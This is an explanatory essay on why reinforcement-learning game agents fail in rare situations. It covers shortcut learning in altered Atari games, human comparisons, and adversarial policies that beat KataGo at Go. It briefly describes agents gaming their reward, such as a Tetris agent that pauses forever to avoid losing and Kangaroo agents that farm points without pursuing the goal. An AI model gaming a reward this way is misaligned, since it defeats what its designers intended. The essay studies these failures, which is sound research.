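# Why game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning fail in rare situations that people handle

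## How learned game players choose moves, and what a rare situation is

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs, called agents, by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a reward such as points or a win, and adjusts itself to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. Games suit this method because a computer can play millions of them and the score shows how each one went. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first studied human games. Its successors learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without any human games and ended up stronger.

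Agents of this kind also blunder in positions that a beginner would handle. The blunders tend to come in situations that the agent rarely or never met in training, so lack of experience is the most obvious possible cause. There are other possible causes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what the agent learns and which games it learns from.

### Situation, action, reward, policy, value

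*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on learning in games, illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning with tic-tac-toe. The situation, or state, is the arrangement of marks on the grid. An action is placing a mark in an empty square. The reward comes only at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The policy is the learned rule for choosing a move in each situation, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. The value V(s) is the reward the agent can expect from situation s onwards if it keeps following its policy.

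For a game this small, we can compute each position's value under perfect play by working backwards from finished games. A position's value is the highest value among the positions the agent can move to if it is the agent's turn, or the lowest among those the opponent can move to if it is the opponent's. The board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and a table can store the value of every position.

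A Go board has 361 points and about 10¹⁷² possible arrangements (many of them illegal), which is too many to store in a table. The agent therefore uses a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. There are far fewer weights than situations. Training on some situations changes the weights, and those same weights determine the agent's answer in every situation it has never seen. Plaat writes that the network gives an unseen state some "(hopefully appropriate)" value or class, and how well the agent plays there depends heavily on whether that output is appropriate.

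### Agents that react and agents that search

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the pattern for agents that play old Atari video games. Their network takes in the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and puts out one number for each joystick action. The number, Q(s,a), estimates the future score if the agent takes action a now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest number, and that is the whole decision. During training the algorithm nudges Q(s,a) towards

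r + γ max Q(s′,a′),

where r is the reward that just came in, s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount that makes later points count for less.

This agent never predicts what the next screen will look like. Mnih and colleagues call the method model-free because it learns from samples of play without estimating how the game works. If the network gives a situation the wrong number, no later step can catch the mistake before the agent acts.

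AlphaZero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, has a second stage. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position as input and gives two outputs, a probability for each move and a forecast of the result between −1 and +1. The first output is the policy. The part that produces the second is called the **value network**, although in AlphaZero both outputs come from branches of a single network.

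The program then runs a **tree search**, which examines possible continuations before it moves. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) divides each simulated continuation into three phases. In selection, the program steps down the tree of continuations it has already examined, using a formula that favours moves that have done well so far, have a high probability under the policy, or have been tried few times. In expansion, it reaches a position at the edge of the tree, adds the possible replies, and runs the network to get its two outputs. In backpropagation, it carries the forecast back up the path and updates the running average at each position, then starts again from the top. Each simulated continuation counts as one **visit**. AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in training, and in matches it played the move with the most visits.

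Search can correct the policy's initial ranking of moves. A move the policy rated highly stops collecting visits once the positions that follow it are evaluated as bad. The search still depends on the network, though, because the policy guides which moves it explores and the value network evaluates the positions where it stops. The rules of the game determine the evaluation only when a continuation reaches the end of the game. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging over many positions tends to cancel the network's errors, but the errors don't cancel if the value network misjudges a whole family of positions in the same way.

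KataGo, an open-source Go program introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), follows the same design. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's policy is competitive with top professionals even with the search switched off. So a Go agent can play very well without looking ahead, at least in the positions that normal games produce.

### One round of self-play

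AlphaZero and KataGo learn by **self-play**, which means from games against themselves or their earlier versions. A round goes like this.

1. The current network plays both sides of a game. Before each move, the program runs its tree search.
2. The program turns the visits into move probabilities, so that a move with 400 of 800 visits gets a probability of one half. It stores these with the position, then draws its actual move from them, which keeps the games varied.
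3. The game ends and the rules give the result z. Only now, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out, can the program attach a result to each stored position, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it was.
4. The game joins a store of recent games, and the oldest games drop out.
5. Training draws positions from the store and adjusts the weights. Silver and colleagues minimise

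   (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a forecast v that differs from the result. The second penalises move probabilities p that differ from the search probabilities π. The third penalises large weights θ.
6. The updated network plays the next games.

The loop improves play because searching ahead finds better moves than the policy alone. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the new games as "of slightly better quality" than the stored ones, and the network then learns to imitate the better play. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go this way.

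Wu notes that each game gives the value network only one noisy result, a win or a loss, which doesn't show what part of the board caused it. KataGo therefore also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. Over millions of games, training eventually links a common mistake to the losses it causes, but it may never do so for a mistake that appears in only a handful of games.

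### Which situations end up in training

These agents learn from examples generated by their own play. Mnih and colleagues point out that if an agent currently prefers to move left, its training samples will come mostly from the left-hand side, and if it switches to preferring right, they will come mostly from the right. Plaat warns of "myopia, or tunnel vision" in agents that learn only from the policy they are following. In self-play, the opponent has the same gaps in experience, so if neither side ever tries a certain plan, the agent never learns how to respond to it.

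Designers add randomness to counter this. After its early training, the Atari agent makes a random move one time in ten. KataGo mixes noise into the policy at the start of each full search, with a quarter of the total weight, so that the search also tries moves to which the policy gives low probability. This helps the agent find single surprising moves, but it helps much less with a plan that needs many of them in a row. If each such move had a one in a hundred chance, ten in a row would occur about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

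**Coverage** is how often training includes the kinds of situations the agent later meets. The agent doesn't need to have trained on the exact positions. AlphaZero trained on about 2.9 billion positions (700,000 steps of 4,096 each), a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁷² possible arrangements of a Go board, yet it plays very well in positions it has never seen. There is no agreed list of kinds, and the network may process two positions very differently even if they look alike to a person.

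A **rare situation** is one that is legal and possible but of a kind that almost never occurs in training. Training minimises average error, so a blunder that could arise in one game out of a million barely affects the result. The agent can misjudge such a situation completely and still look close to perfect.

**Out-of-distribution** describes situations drawn from a different mix than the training data. The term covers more than rare situations. For example, a video game with altered colours shows the agent screens that the original game could never produce. An opponent who steers the game toward strange positions also changes the mix, but does so using only legal moves.

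A **shortcut** is a learned cue or rule that gives the right action in training but is not what makes the action right. Suppose a lodger has to put out either the green bin or the grey one every Tuesday. The council publishes a calendar, but he has never read it and copies his neighbours instead. This works for fifty weeks, and then the neighbours get it wrong, and so does he. Copying was his shortcut, and the week of the neighbours' mistake was a rare situation that his fifty weeks did not cover. If he now moves to a street of students who put out the wrong bin half the time, his Tuesdays are out-of-distribution, though any one of them could have happened on his old street.

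Fifty more ordinary weeks would not have helped him, because copying and following the calendar give the same result in all of them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about image recognition. If cows in the training pictures nearly always stand on grass, the network can identify them by the grass, and it then fails to recognise a cow on a beach. When two rules fit all the training examples, the examples can't show which one the designer intended. Geirhos and colleagues also count loopholes in the reward as shortcuts, such as the one used by a program that paused Tetris for ever to avoid losing. The failures in chess and Go need a different explanation, because the reward there is exactly right and the agent still loses.

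"It lacked the data" and "it learned a shortcut" are partly the same explanation. A shortcut survives because training lacks the situations that would expose it. Once those situations are added, the agent may learn the intended rule, as the first explanation suggests, or it may learn another shortcut.

### Planning, rule understanding and common sense

People who watch an agent blunder often say that it "doesn't really understand" the game. That can mean at least three things.

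**Planning** is choosing an action by working out its consequences from a model or the rules of the game. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) notes that many definitions require explicit deliberation with a model. AlphaZero's search meets that requirement, but the Atari agent's single pass through its network does not. A large network might still carry out something like a search internally, so *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a looser definition, under which an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions and evaluates them by their predicted consequences, whatever the mechanism. By that definition, an agent without a tree search may still plan, and finding out requires examining the computation inside its network.

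**Rule understanding** is knowing a game's rules and goal well enough to work out what to do in a position never seen before. AlphaZero doesn't fit this definition neatly. Its programmers gave the search the exact rules, which it uses to generate legal positions, detect the end of a game and score it. The value network can't follow the rules forward from a position, and learns to judge positions from results. AlphaZero can therefore apply every rule perfectly and still misjudge a position whose outcome the rules already determine. In other games, the player isn't given the rules. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player must discover how each game works and what its goal is.

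**Common sense** is the general knowledge of objects, causes and goals that people bring to a new task, such as knowing that ladders are for climbing and that keys open doors. People learn it outside the game, and little of it helps in Go.

Planning, common sense and knowledge of the rules don't always occur together. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, planned extensively but had no common sense. A child who has just learned the chess moves knows the rules but may not plan past the next capture. An adult facing an unfamiliar video game has common sense but doesn't yet know the rules.

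### What could settle the matter

When a strong agent fails where a person does not, which of these does it lack? Or does it lack only data, so that enough examples of the right kind would close the gap?

Testing an agent on a slightly changed video game can show that its policy relied on details a person would ignore. Failure on such a test is weaker evidence about whether the agent understands the game, because it never trained on the changed version, and that gap in its training might be enough to explain the failure. Another approach is to train an opponent, the **adversary**, to beat one particular agent, the **victim**. Geirhos and colleagues describe attacks of this general type as tests on the worst-case data for a given model. A successful attack proves that the victim has a weakness, but not how often an ordinary opponent would find it by chance. In games small enough for a computer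 to calculate the correct move, mistakes can be identified with certainty, though such games may be poor substitutes for Go. Mathematical theory sets limits on what a learner can guarantee about situations missing from its data, but does not by itself establish whether a given agent runs into those limits.

Interventions give better evidence about why an agent fails. If researchers add the rare situations to training and both the original failure and similar ones disappear, the cause was mainly a lack of training data. If a slightly different version of the failure appears, the agent has probably replaced one shortcut with another. Researchers can test for a lack of planning by letting the program search longer before it moves. If this corrects a blunder, the program could have found a better move with the rules and network it already had, but it stopped searching too soon. Models with broad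 knowledge from text and images bring something like common sense to a new game, so their results can help show whether other agents fail for lack of it, provided the game is new to the models.

Claims about how people choose moves also need evidence, because a person can play the right move without understanding the position. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a machine with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its success, and one of their examples of a shortcut is a student who does well in an exam by memorising a chapter. Only experiments on people can show how much of their play comes from planning and how much from past experience of similar situations.

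## Familiar video games with small changes

Researchers can find out what a policy relies on by training an agent on a game, changing one thing, and watching it play without further training. Kansky and colleagues at Vicarious did this in 2017 with Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. When they raised the paddle slightly or put an unbreakable barrier in front of the bricks, an agent trained on the ordinary game lost most of its score. But a barrier makes Breakout harder, so people might have scored lower too.

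To address that objection, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, 2025) mostly chose changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, and they also had people play the changed versions. They call their collection of altered games HackAtari.

### Editing the console's memory

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which hold the state of the game, such as the height of a paddle, the position of a car and the number of lives left. Researchers run the games on an emulator, a program that imitates the console and lets them overwrite any byte during play. To freeze a paddle, HackAtari keeps writing the old height back into memory. The game still draws the picture and calculates collisions from the values in memory, so everything else behaves as usual.

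Some edits remove a difficulty. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, one edit stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her baby, another edit removes the monkeys and the falling coconuts. Other edits change only how the game looks, for instance by turning the player's boxer red.

### Pong without looking at the ball

In Pong, two paddles move up and down at opposite edges of the screen and hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls the right paddle and the game controls the left. HackAtari's "lazy enemy" edit makes the left paddle stand still after each return until the agent hits the ball. This should help the agent, because its opponent now starts moving late for every shot. Final scores can range from −21 to 21. With the edit, the score of DQN, the Atari agent introduced by Mnih and colleagues, fell from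 19 to −15.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) had already found the reason in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The opponent's paddle, on the left, follows the height of the ball with a small delay, even while the ball is moving away from it, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the paddle. They let a player that moved at random run for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6%. The paddle may even be the better guide, because the console makes the ball flicker.

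In ordinary Pong, the left paddle follows the ball, so an agent can return most shots by keeping its own paddle level with the left one. Suppose the ball leaves the left paddle at height 100 and reaches the agent's side at height 140. By then the left paddle has also moved to about 140, and the agent's paddle, at 16 pixels, is usually tall enough to make up for the small delay in following it. If the left paddle stays at 100 instead, the agent's paddle stays there too, and the ball passes 40 pixels away.

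The researchers noticed this because they had built an agent whose reasoning they could read. Their SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) start from a list of the objects on the screen, compute relations such as the distance between two of them, and choose an action with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests. In Pong, the tests compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball. This did not show whether ordinary agents, which work from pixels, did the same, so the researchers tested both kinds of agent with the opponent's paddle invisible but still playing. Both dropped to about the level of random play.

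Nobody had seen this before because it is hard to detect from saliency maps or ordinary play. Researchers often check an agent with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. The maps for Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, roughly what a sensible player would watch. But the maps don't show how the network uses these objects, so "move to where the ball is going" and "stay level with the other paddle" can produce much the same map. Watching the agent play ordinary Pong doesn't distinguish the rules either, because they call for nearly the same moves.

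Once they knew the cause, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues fixed the problem easily. They deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained again, without adding any unusual games, and the new agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. Ordinary Pong contained everything an agent needed to learn to follow the ball, but the original agents had learned something else because it worked just as well. This is one of the field's clearest examples of a shortcut. In an earlier example, agents playing the platform game CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, and ignored the coin when it was placed somewhere else. The Pong fix requires a person to know which object to delete, which is hard for a game nobody has analysed.

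### Seventeen games and 32 changes

To check whether Pong was an oddity, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games with a total of 32 changes. Six of the training algorithms work from pixels. DQN and three relatives (MDQN, C51 and i-DQN) learn the value of each action, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly, using a value estimate as a guide. The agents trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of non-stop play at the console's 60 frames a second. After training, the researchers froze the weights and ran 30 games on each version.

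For 15 of the games, people played one changed version too. Each person got a single game, with 10 to 15 minutes of practice on the original, then 15 minutes of scored play on the original, then 15 minutes on the changed version. The study recruited them online and paid them £7 plus a bonus of up to £3 for high scores. Of the 160 who finished, 128 remained after the researchers removed those who had stopped trying, had technical trouble or had skipped a phase. (Elsewhere the paper says 134. No second version had appeared by January 2026 to settle the matter, but the 128 at least comes with an account of who dropped out.)

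These are some of the average scores, with the original game before the arrow and the changed version after it.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing, player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
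| Breakout, paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Frostbite, ice floes in an easy layout | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no hazards | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Asterix, player is Obelix | 10,212 → 3,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
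| Ms. Pac-Man, different level | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA held up best of the six agents, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. PPO lost that much on 13 games and DQN on 14. In a poster by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, which uses a scale where random play is 0 and a human reference score is 1, IMPALA lost about 0.5 on average and the other five lost between 1.0 and 1.4.

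One of IMPALA's ten losses, in Bowling, is doubtful. The calculation first subtracts a random player's score on each version, which is sensible because an edit can change how many points are available. IMPALA's raw score in Bowling rose from 45 to 62, but the random player's rose from 63 to 90, so the calculation counts a large loss for IMPALA. However, IMPALA already scored worse than random on the original game, so it had little skill to lose. In the other nine games, the collapse is clear from the raw scores.

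People's average score rose on 13 of the 15 games. It fell slightly in Bank Heist, from 269 to 242, and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man, where the edit sends the player to a different level that isn't obviously easier. The agents' scores in Ms. Pac-Man fell much further, by more than 80% for IMPALA and about 95% for PPO.

### The agents did not all fail for one reason

PPO receives the screen in greyscale, so making the boxer red changed only the boxer's brightness, but that was enough to take PPO's score from near-perfect to nothing. The effect depends on which object changes. In Breakout, PPO scored 391 with the original colours and 413 with all the bricks turned red, but only 4 with the paddle and ball turned red. DQN was sensitive to position as well. In Space Invaders, moving the shields one pixel to the right cut its score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them three pixels cut it to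 475. Neither shift had much effect on PPO.

In Kangaroo, by contrast, the agent's failure in an easier version of the game reflects the scoring as much as the agent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues point out that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing up to the baby, so agents trained on the score tend to stay downstairs and punch. Removing the monkeys removes that source of points, and the agent never learned to climb. Geirhos and colleagues also class this kind of reward loophole as a shortcut. Seaquest looks similar. With no enemy submarines or sharks to shoot, the points have to come from rescuing divers, and PPO and IMPALA scored zero.

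HackAtari alters Freeway in two ways that both stop every car. In the version that people played, some of the stopped cars stand in new positions on the road. In the other, the cars stop at the edge. IMPALA scored 35 on the first version and 11 on the second, while PPO scored 8 and 39. Each agent did badly on only one version, so the lack of moving traffic can't by itself explain the failures. An agent that understood that the goal is to get across should have done well on both. Perhaps some of the networks had learned to wait while a car is in a certain place, and so kept waiting when a car was stopped there, but nobody has examined the networks to check.

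Some simplifications helped agents as much as one would hope. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stopped moving, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 and DQN's roughly quadrupled. In Asterix, IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218. Part of that gain is an effect of scoring, since even a random player's score rose about ninefold, but IMPALA's rose about 68-fold.

### Giving the agent objects instead of pixels

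If agents fail because of colours and stray pixels, one remedy is to give them the objects directly. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, mask the screen so that only the objects relevant to the task remain. The simplest version shows each object as a plain rectangle, and another gives each type of object its own layer. Other agents, such as SCoBots, go further and receive only a list of numbers for positions and sizes instead of a picture.

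Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested such agents, all trained with PPO, on the same changes. Changes of colour had almost no effect on the agent that saw plain rectangles. It scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the boxer turned red, and went from 259 to 256 in Breakout. In River Raid it went from 7,958 to 7,850, while the pixel agent fell from 16,186 to 368. This is close to guaranteed for the rectangle agent, since a plain rectangle doesn't include the object's colour. The agent that saw masks preserving each object's original appearance was less protected, and fell from 216 to 99 in Breakout.

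Object-based input helped much less when the changes affected how the game behaves. Every agent with masks scored 0 in Bank Heist after two of the banks became police cars, and every object-based agent scored 0 in Kangaroo without hazards and in Seaquest without enemies. The rectangle agent crossed the road 33 times in ordinary Freeway but never crossed it after the cars stopped.

In Pong, the score of the agent with the list of numbers fell from 19 to −20 when the opponent stood still, which is worse than the pixel agents did. Its input gave the exact heights of both the ball and the opponent's paddle at every moment, so a shortcut based on the paddle was as easy to learn as the proper rule of tracking the ball. SCoBots went from 16 to 17, probably because their designers had already removed the opponent from the list. So the designers' knowledge of the game helped more than the object format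 did.

On the poster's scale, the object-based agents lost between 0.2 and 0.7 on average, compared with 1.0 or more for most pixel agents. Some of that advantage exists because the object-based agents scored lower before the games were changed. The mask agents had trained for only 40 million frames. SCoBots, which had the smallest average loss, scored 21 in ordinary Breakout and 0 in ordinary Kangaroo, so its Kangaroo score couldn't fall.

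### Evidence that some skill carries over

In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) found that agents keep some of what they learned when a game changes, though the HackAtari results alone might suggest otherwise. Many Atari cartridges came with switches that select variants of the game, which the original designers meant as a progression for human players. Rusu and colleagues used all the variants of three games, without editing them, for a total of 72: 32 of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway. The Space Invaders variants are all the combinations of five changes, including moving shields, faster bombs and invisible invaders.

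They trained an agent called Rainbow-IQN, a much improved DQN, on the basic version of each game and tested it on the others. Without further training (zero-shot transfer), it sometimes kept a significant part of its skill, but the results were very uneven. A statistical analysis traced much of the unevenness to combinations of changes, which could hurt performance in ways that the same changes did not individually. After 10 million more training steps on the new variant, the agent usually did better than it would have without its earlier experience.

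Rusu and colleagues reported the best three runs from a search over training settings, which somewhat overstates the agents' performance. Even so, the result suggests that the policy consists of more than brittle tricks, because a network that had learned nothing useful would not help later training.

The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Most of the designers' variants make the game harder for people, while HackAtari's edits mostly make it easier, but difficulty for people may not predict how well an agent copes. Heavier traffic in Freeway makes the game harder, but it still consists of moving cars, which the agent has seen millions of times. A road full of parked cars is easier for people but unlike anything in the agent's training. A policy that depends on familiar cues should therefore handle heavier traffic better than parked cars.

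### Were people and agents doing the same test?

The title of the HackAtari paper makes a claim about humans, but the paper has weaker evidence about humans than about agents.

The agents could not learn during the test, but the people had 15 minutes with the changed game, and their scores include whatever they learned in that time. The averaging may also hide early failures. For each person, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest quarter of the games and averaged the rest. That is a reasonable defence against flukes, but a person who was baffled by the first game and fine from the second onwards may look like someone who was never baffled. The study therefore shows that people adapt within a quarter of an hour, but not that they adapt at once, as the agents had to.

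Everyone also played the original first and the changed version second. Beginners improve with practice, so some of the gain might have come from playing any version for another 15 minutes. No group played the original twice, so the effect of practice wasn't measured. Practice probably can't explain all of the results, since Frostbite scores rose more than fivefold, but it could easily account for the gain in Boxing, where the average went from −3 to −1. Only eight or nine people played each game, and the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the changed Frostbite runs from 1,369 to 15,306.

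People had information that the agents lacked. Before playing, they read a description of the game's objective, scoring and controls. A person who has read that the kangaroo is there to rescue her baby knows what to do when the monkeys disappear. The agent had only the score to learn from, and it had learned to punch monkeys for points. People also know from ordinary life what roads and ladders are.

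The people were not very good at the games. In the table, PPO's score on the changed version of Pong (−15) is about what the participants scored on the ordinary version, and its reduced score in Boxing is level with theirs. Even after its score in Breakout collapsed, IMPALA scored seven times as much as they did. On the changed versions, people outscored IMPALA in ten of the 15 games, three of those by very little. Percentages hide this because an agent with a score near the top of the scale can lose a lot, while a beginner can hardly do worse.

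Even so, changing a boxer's colour can lower PPO's score from 99 to −1, and that result doesn't depend on how well people play. But the design can't show how large the gap is between human and machine adaptation.

Luo and colleagues argue in their survey that a test of generalisation must state how much adaptation it allows, because playing a changed game without extra training and playing it after extra training are different abilities. For HackAtari, that would mean reporting people's first game on the changed version separately and comparing it with the frozen agent's performance. It would also mean adding a second comparison in which the agent can keep learning for as long as the people did. Fifteen minutes of play is 54,000 frames. The extra training that helped in Rusu and colleagues' experiments took 10 million steps, at least 185 times as much, so it isn't evidence that agents can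 adapt as quickly as people.

A fair test would give people and agents the same information about the goal, or give it to neither. It would include a group of people who play the original game twice. It would also train a new agent on each changed version to establish what score is possible there. Without that score, a drop in Ms. Pac-Man could reflect either a failure to adapt or a harder maze.

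It would need skilled players too. The paper's participants scored far below the reference scores it lists for experienced humans. In Pong, they averaged −15, compared with a reference score of 14.6. Someone who has played one version of Pong for weeks may have picked up a few habits that depend on the opponent's paddle, and might well play worse when it stops moving. It would be interesting to measure how many points that player loses before noticing the change.

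## Losses to human players and to opponents trained to beat one agent

Unlike in the altered Atari games, an agent in an ordinary match plays by the rules it trained on, and only the opponent is new.

### What match records show

AlphaGo's one loss to Lee Sedol, in the fourth game of their 2016 match, is the best-known case. Lee's 78th move was a wedge in the middle of the board, and DeepMind later said AlphaGo's network had given it about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake, but that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning didn't drop until around move 87.

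This may well have been a blunder in a rare situation, but we can't tell from a single game what caused it. DeepMind never released that version of AlphaGo, so outsiders can't recreate the position and test whether moving a stone removes the error.

OpenAI Five is a program that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. Days later, OpenAI let the public play against it for a long weekend, partly to find out whether people could exploit it with creative or unfamiliar play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, losing 42 games to 29 teams.

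People abandoned 3,140 of those games, often because they were losing, and OpenAI counted these as wins. Without them the score is 4,075 to 42, or 99.0%, which is hardly worse. The repeated losses are more interesting. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won 10 of the 42. That leaves 32 wins for the other 28 teams, so nearly all of them won just once. (Engadget also has three other teams winning three in a row, but that would bring the losses to at least 44.)

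A team's ten wins don't show whether it found a situation the program had little experience with or was just very good at Dota. The weekend was also a small test compared with the program's training. GamesBeat's *OpenAI Dota* puts all the public games together at 10.7 years of play, about as much as the program generated in 12 minutes of training.

The most recent results against people come from Generals.io, an online game in which two players spread armies over a grid and try to capture each other's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained an agent by self-play, without using any human games, and entered it on the public ladder for two months (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 877 of 1,069 rated games against people. It also beat the two highest-rated humans, 189–67 and 32–18.

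The agent still lost 192 games to people, including 40 to players rated below 80, when the best are above 100. These losses may be only weak evidence of a flaw, because each player in Generals.io sees only part of the board and both move at once, so even a perfect player would sometimes guess wrong. The same losses in Go would be a sign of a serious flaw. To tell bad luck from a real weakness, someone would have to look for a pattern in the lost games, and Straka and colleagues have released the replays needed.

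The agent trained only against its current self, so it may have lost the ability to counter strategies that its later versions stopped using. Straka and colleagues therefore entered a version whose weights are a running average over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, hoping it would retain responses to more opponents. After the early rounds, the averaged version beat the latest one by 65 Elo points on average, which means winning about 59% of the time. But this result comes from games between the two versions, so it doesn't show whether averaging helps against unusual opponents.

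These records can all miss weaknesses, because most opponents are trying to play well and few are looking for a weakness. Go enthusiasts and professionals, for example, had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and to analyse their games. They knew of a few specific sequences that Go programs misplayed, and developers had dealt with those. As far as anyone knows, no one had exploited the much larger weakness before it was found in 2022.

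### Training an adversary against KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a weakness in superhuman Go programs by training another program to look for one. Readers need to know only a few rules of Go to understand the attack.

In Go, two players take turns placing a stone of their own colour, black or white, on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a **group**, and the empty points next to a group are its **liberties**. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called **eyes**, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board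 wins.

The victim was the strongest KataGo network of the time, with its weights frozen. The adversary was a much smaller network that started with random weights. It could place stones or pass like any other player, and it could also run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, which anyone with a copy of the program can do.

The training resembles self-play, except that the adversary plays every game against KataGo and learns only from its own turns, since the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. In self-play, a program's tree search can predict the opponent's replies from the program's own policy, but the adversary's search has to use KataGo's policy. The predictions are imperfect because they leave out KataGo's own search, but running that search inside the adversary's would multiply the computation by the number of KataGo's visits.

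A random network loses every game to a top program and learns very slowly from losing. The researchers therefore trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo first, and moved on to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the final network playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

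In the first attack, the adversary took one corner of the board, scattered hopeless stones through KataGo's much larger area, and passed. KataGo, playing without search, also passed, which ended the game. Two people would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won. But the computer rules leave such stones on the board, so the area around them counted for neither player, and KataGo lost. The attack worked in 99.9% of games.

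*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that some Go players doubted this was a real weakness. But KataGo had trained on these rules, and the researchers had set it to play by them. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value network gave it a better than 99.5% chance of winning after its last move, but it won only three of the games.

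The adversary's own network predicted the final scores of the same games with a typical error of about 2 points, compared with more than 220 for KataGo's network. It has the same general design as KataGo's network and is far smaller, so KataGo's mistake can't come from a limit on what such networks can represent. Unlike KataGo, the adversary had trained on games like these.

The researchers then blocked KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, which completely stopped the trick from working. They trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it learned to win by capturing stones. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo and less than 2% as many games.

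### How the adversary builds and captures a ring

An expert player on the team went through one of the wins move by move. KataGo played black with 1,600 visits per move.

1. The adversary opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances is above 90%.
2. At move 20, the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board that looks dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it stays near the edges and lets KataGo have the centre.
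3. KataGo's stones surround the small group and join up behind it, so that they form a ring.
4. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. This takes more than 100 moves, many of which KataGo doesn't answer.
5. At move 189, the adversary closes the last way out. Up to then, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin.

The expert thought that any human of KataGo's usual strength would easily find the saving move, and that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might find it. In games like this one, KataGo's value network typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

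With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is far stronger than any human, but the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search lowers that figure, but *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the project's website, lists wins against KataGo even with 10 million visits.

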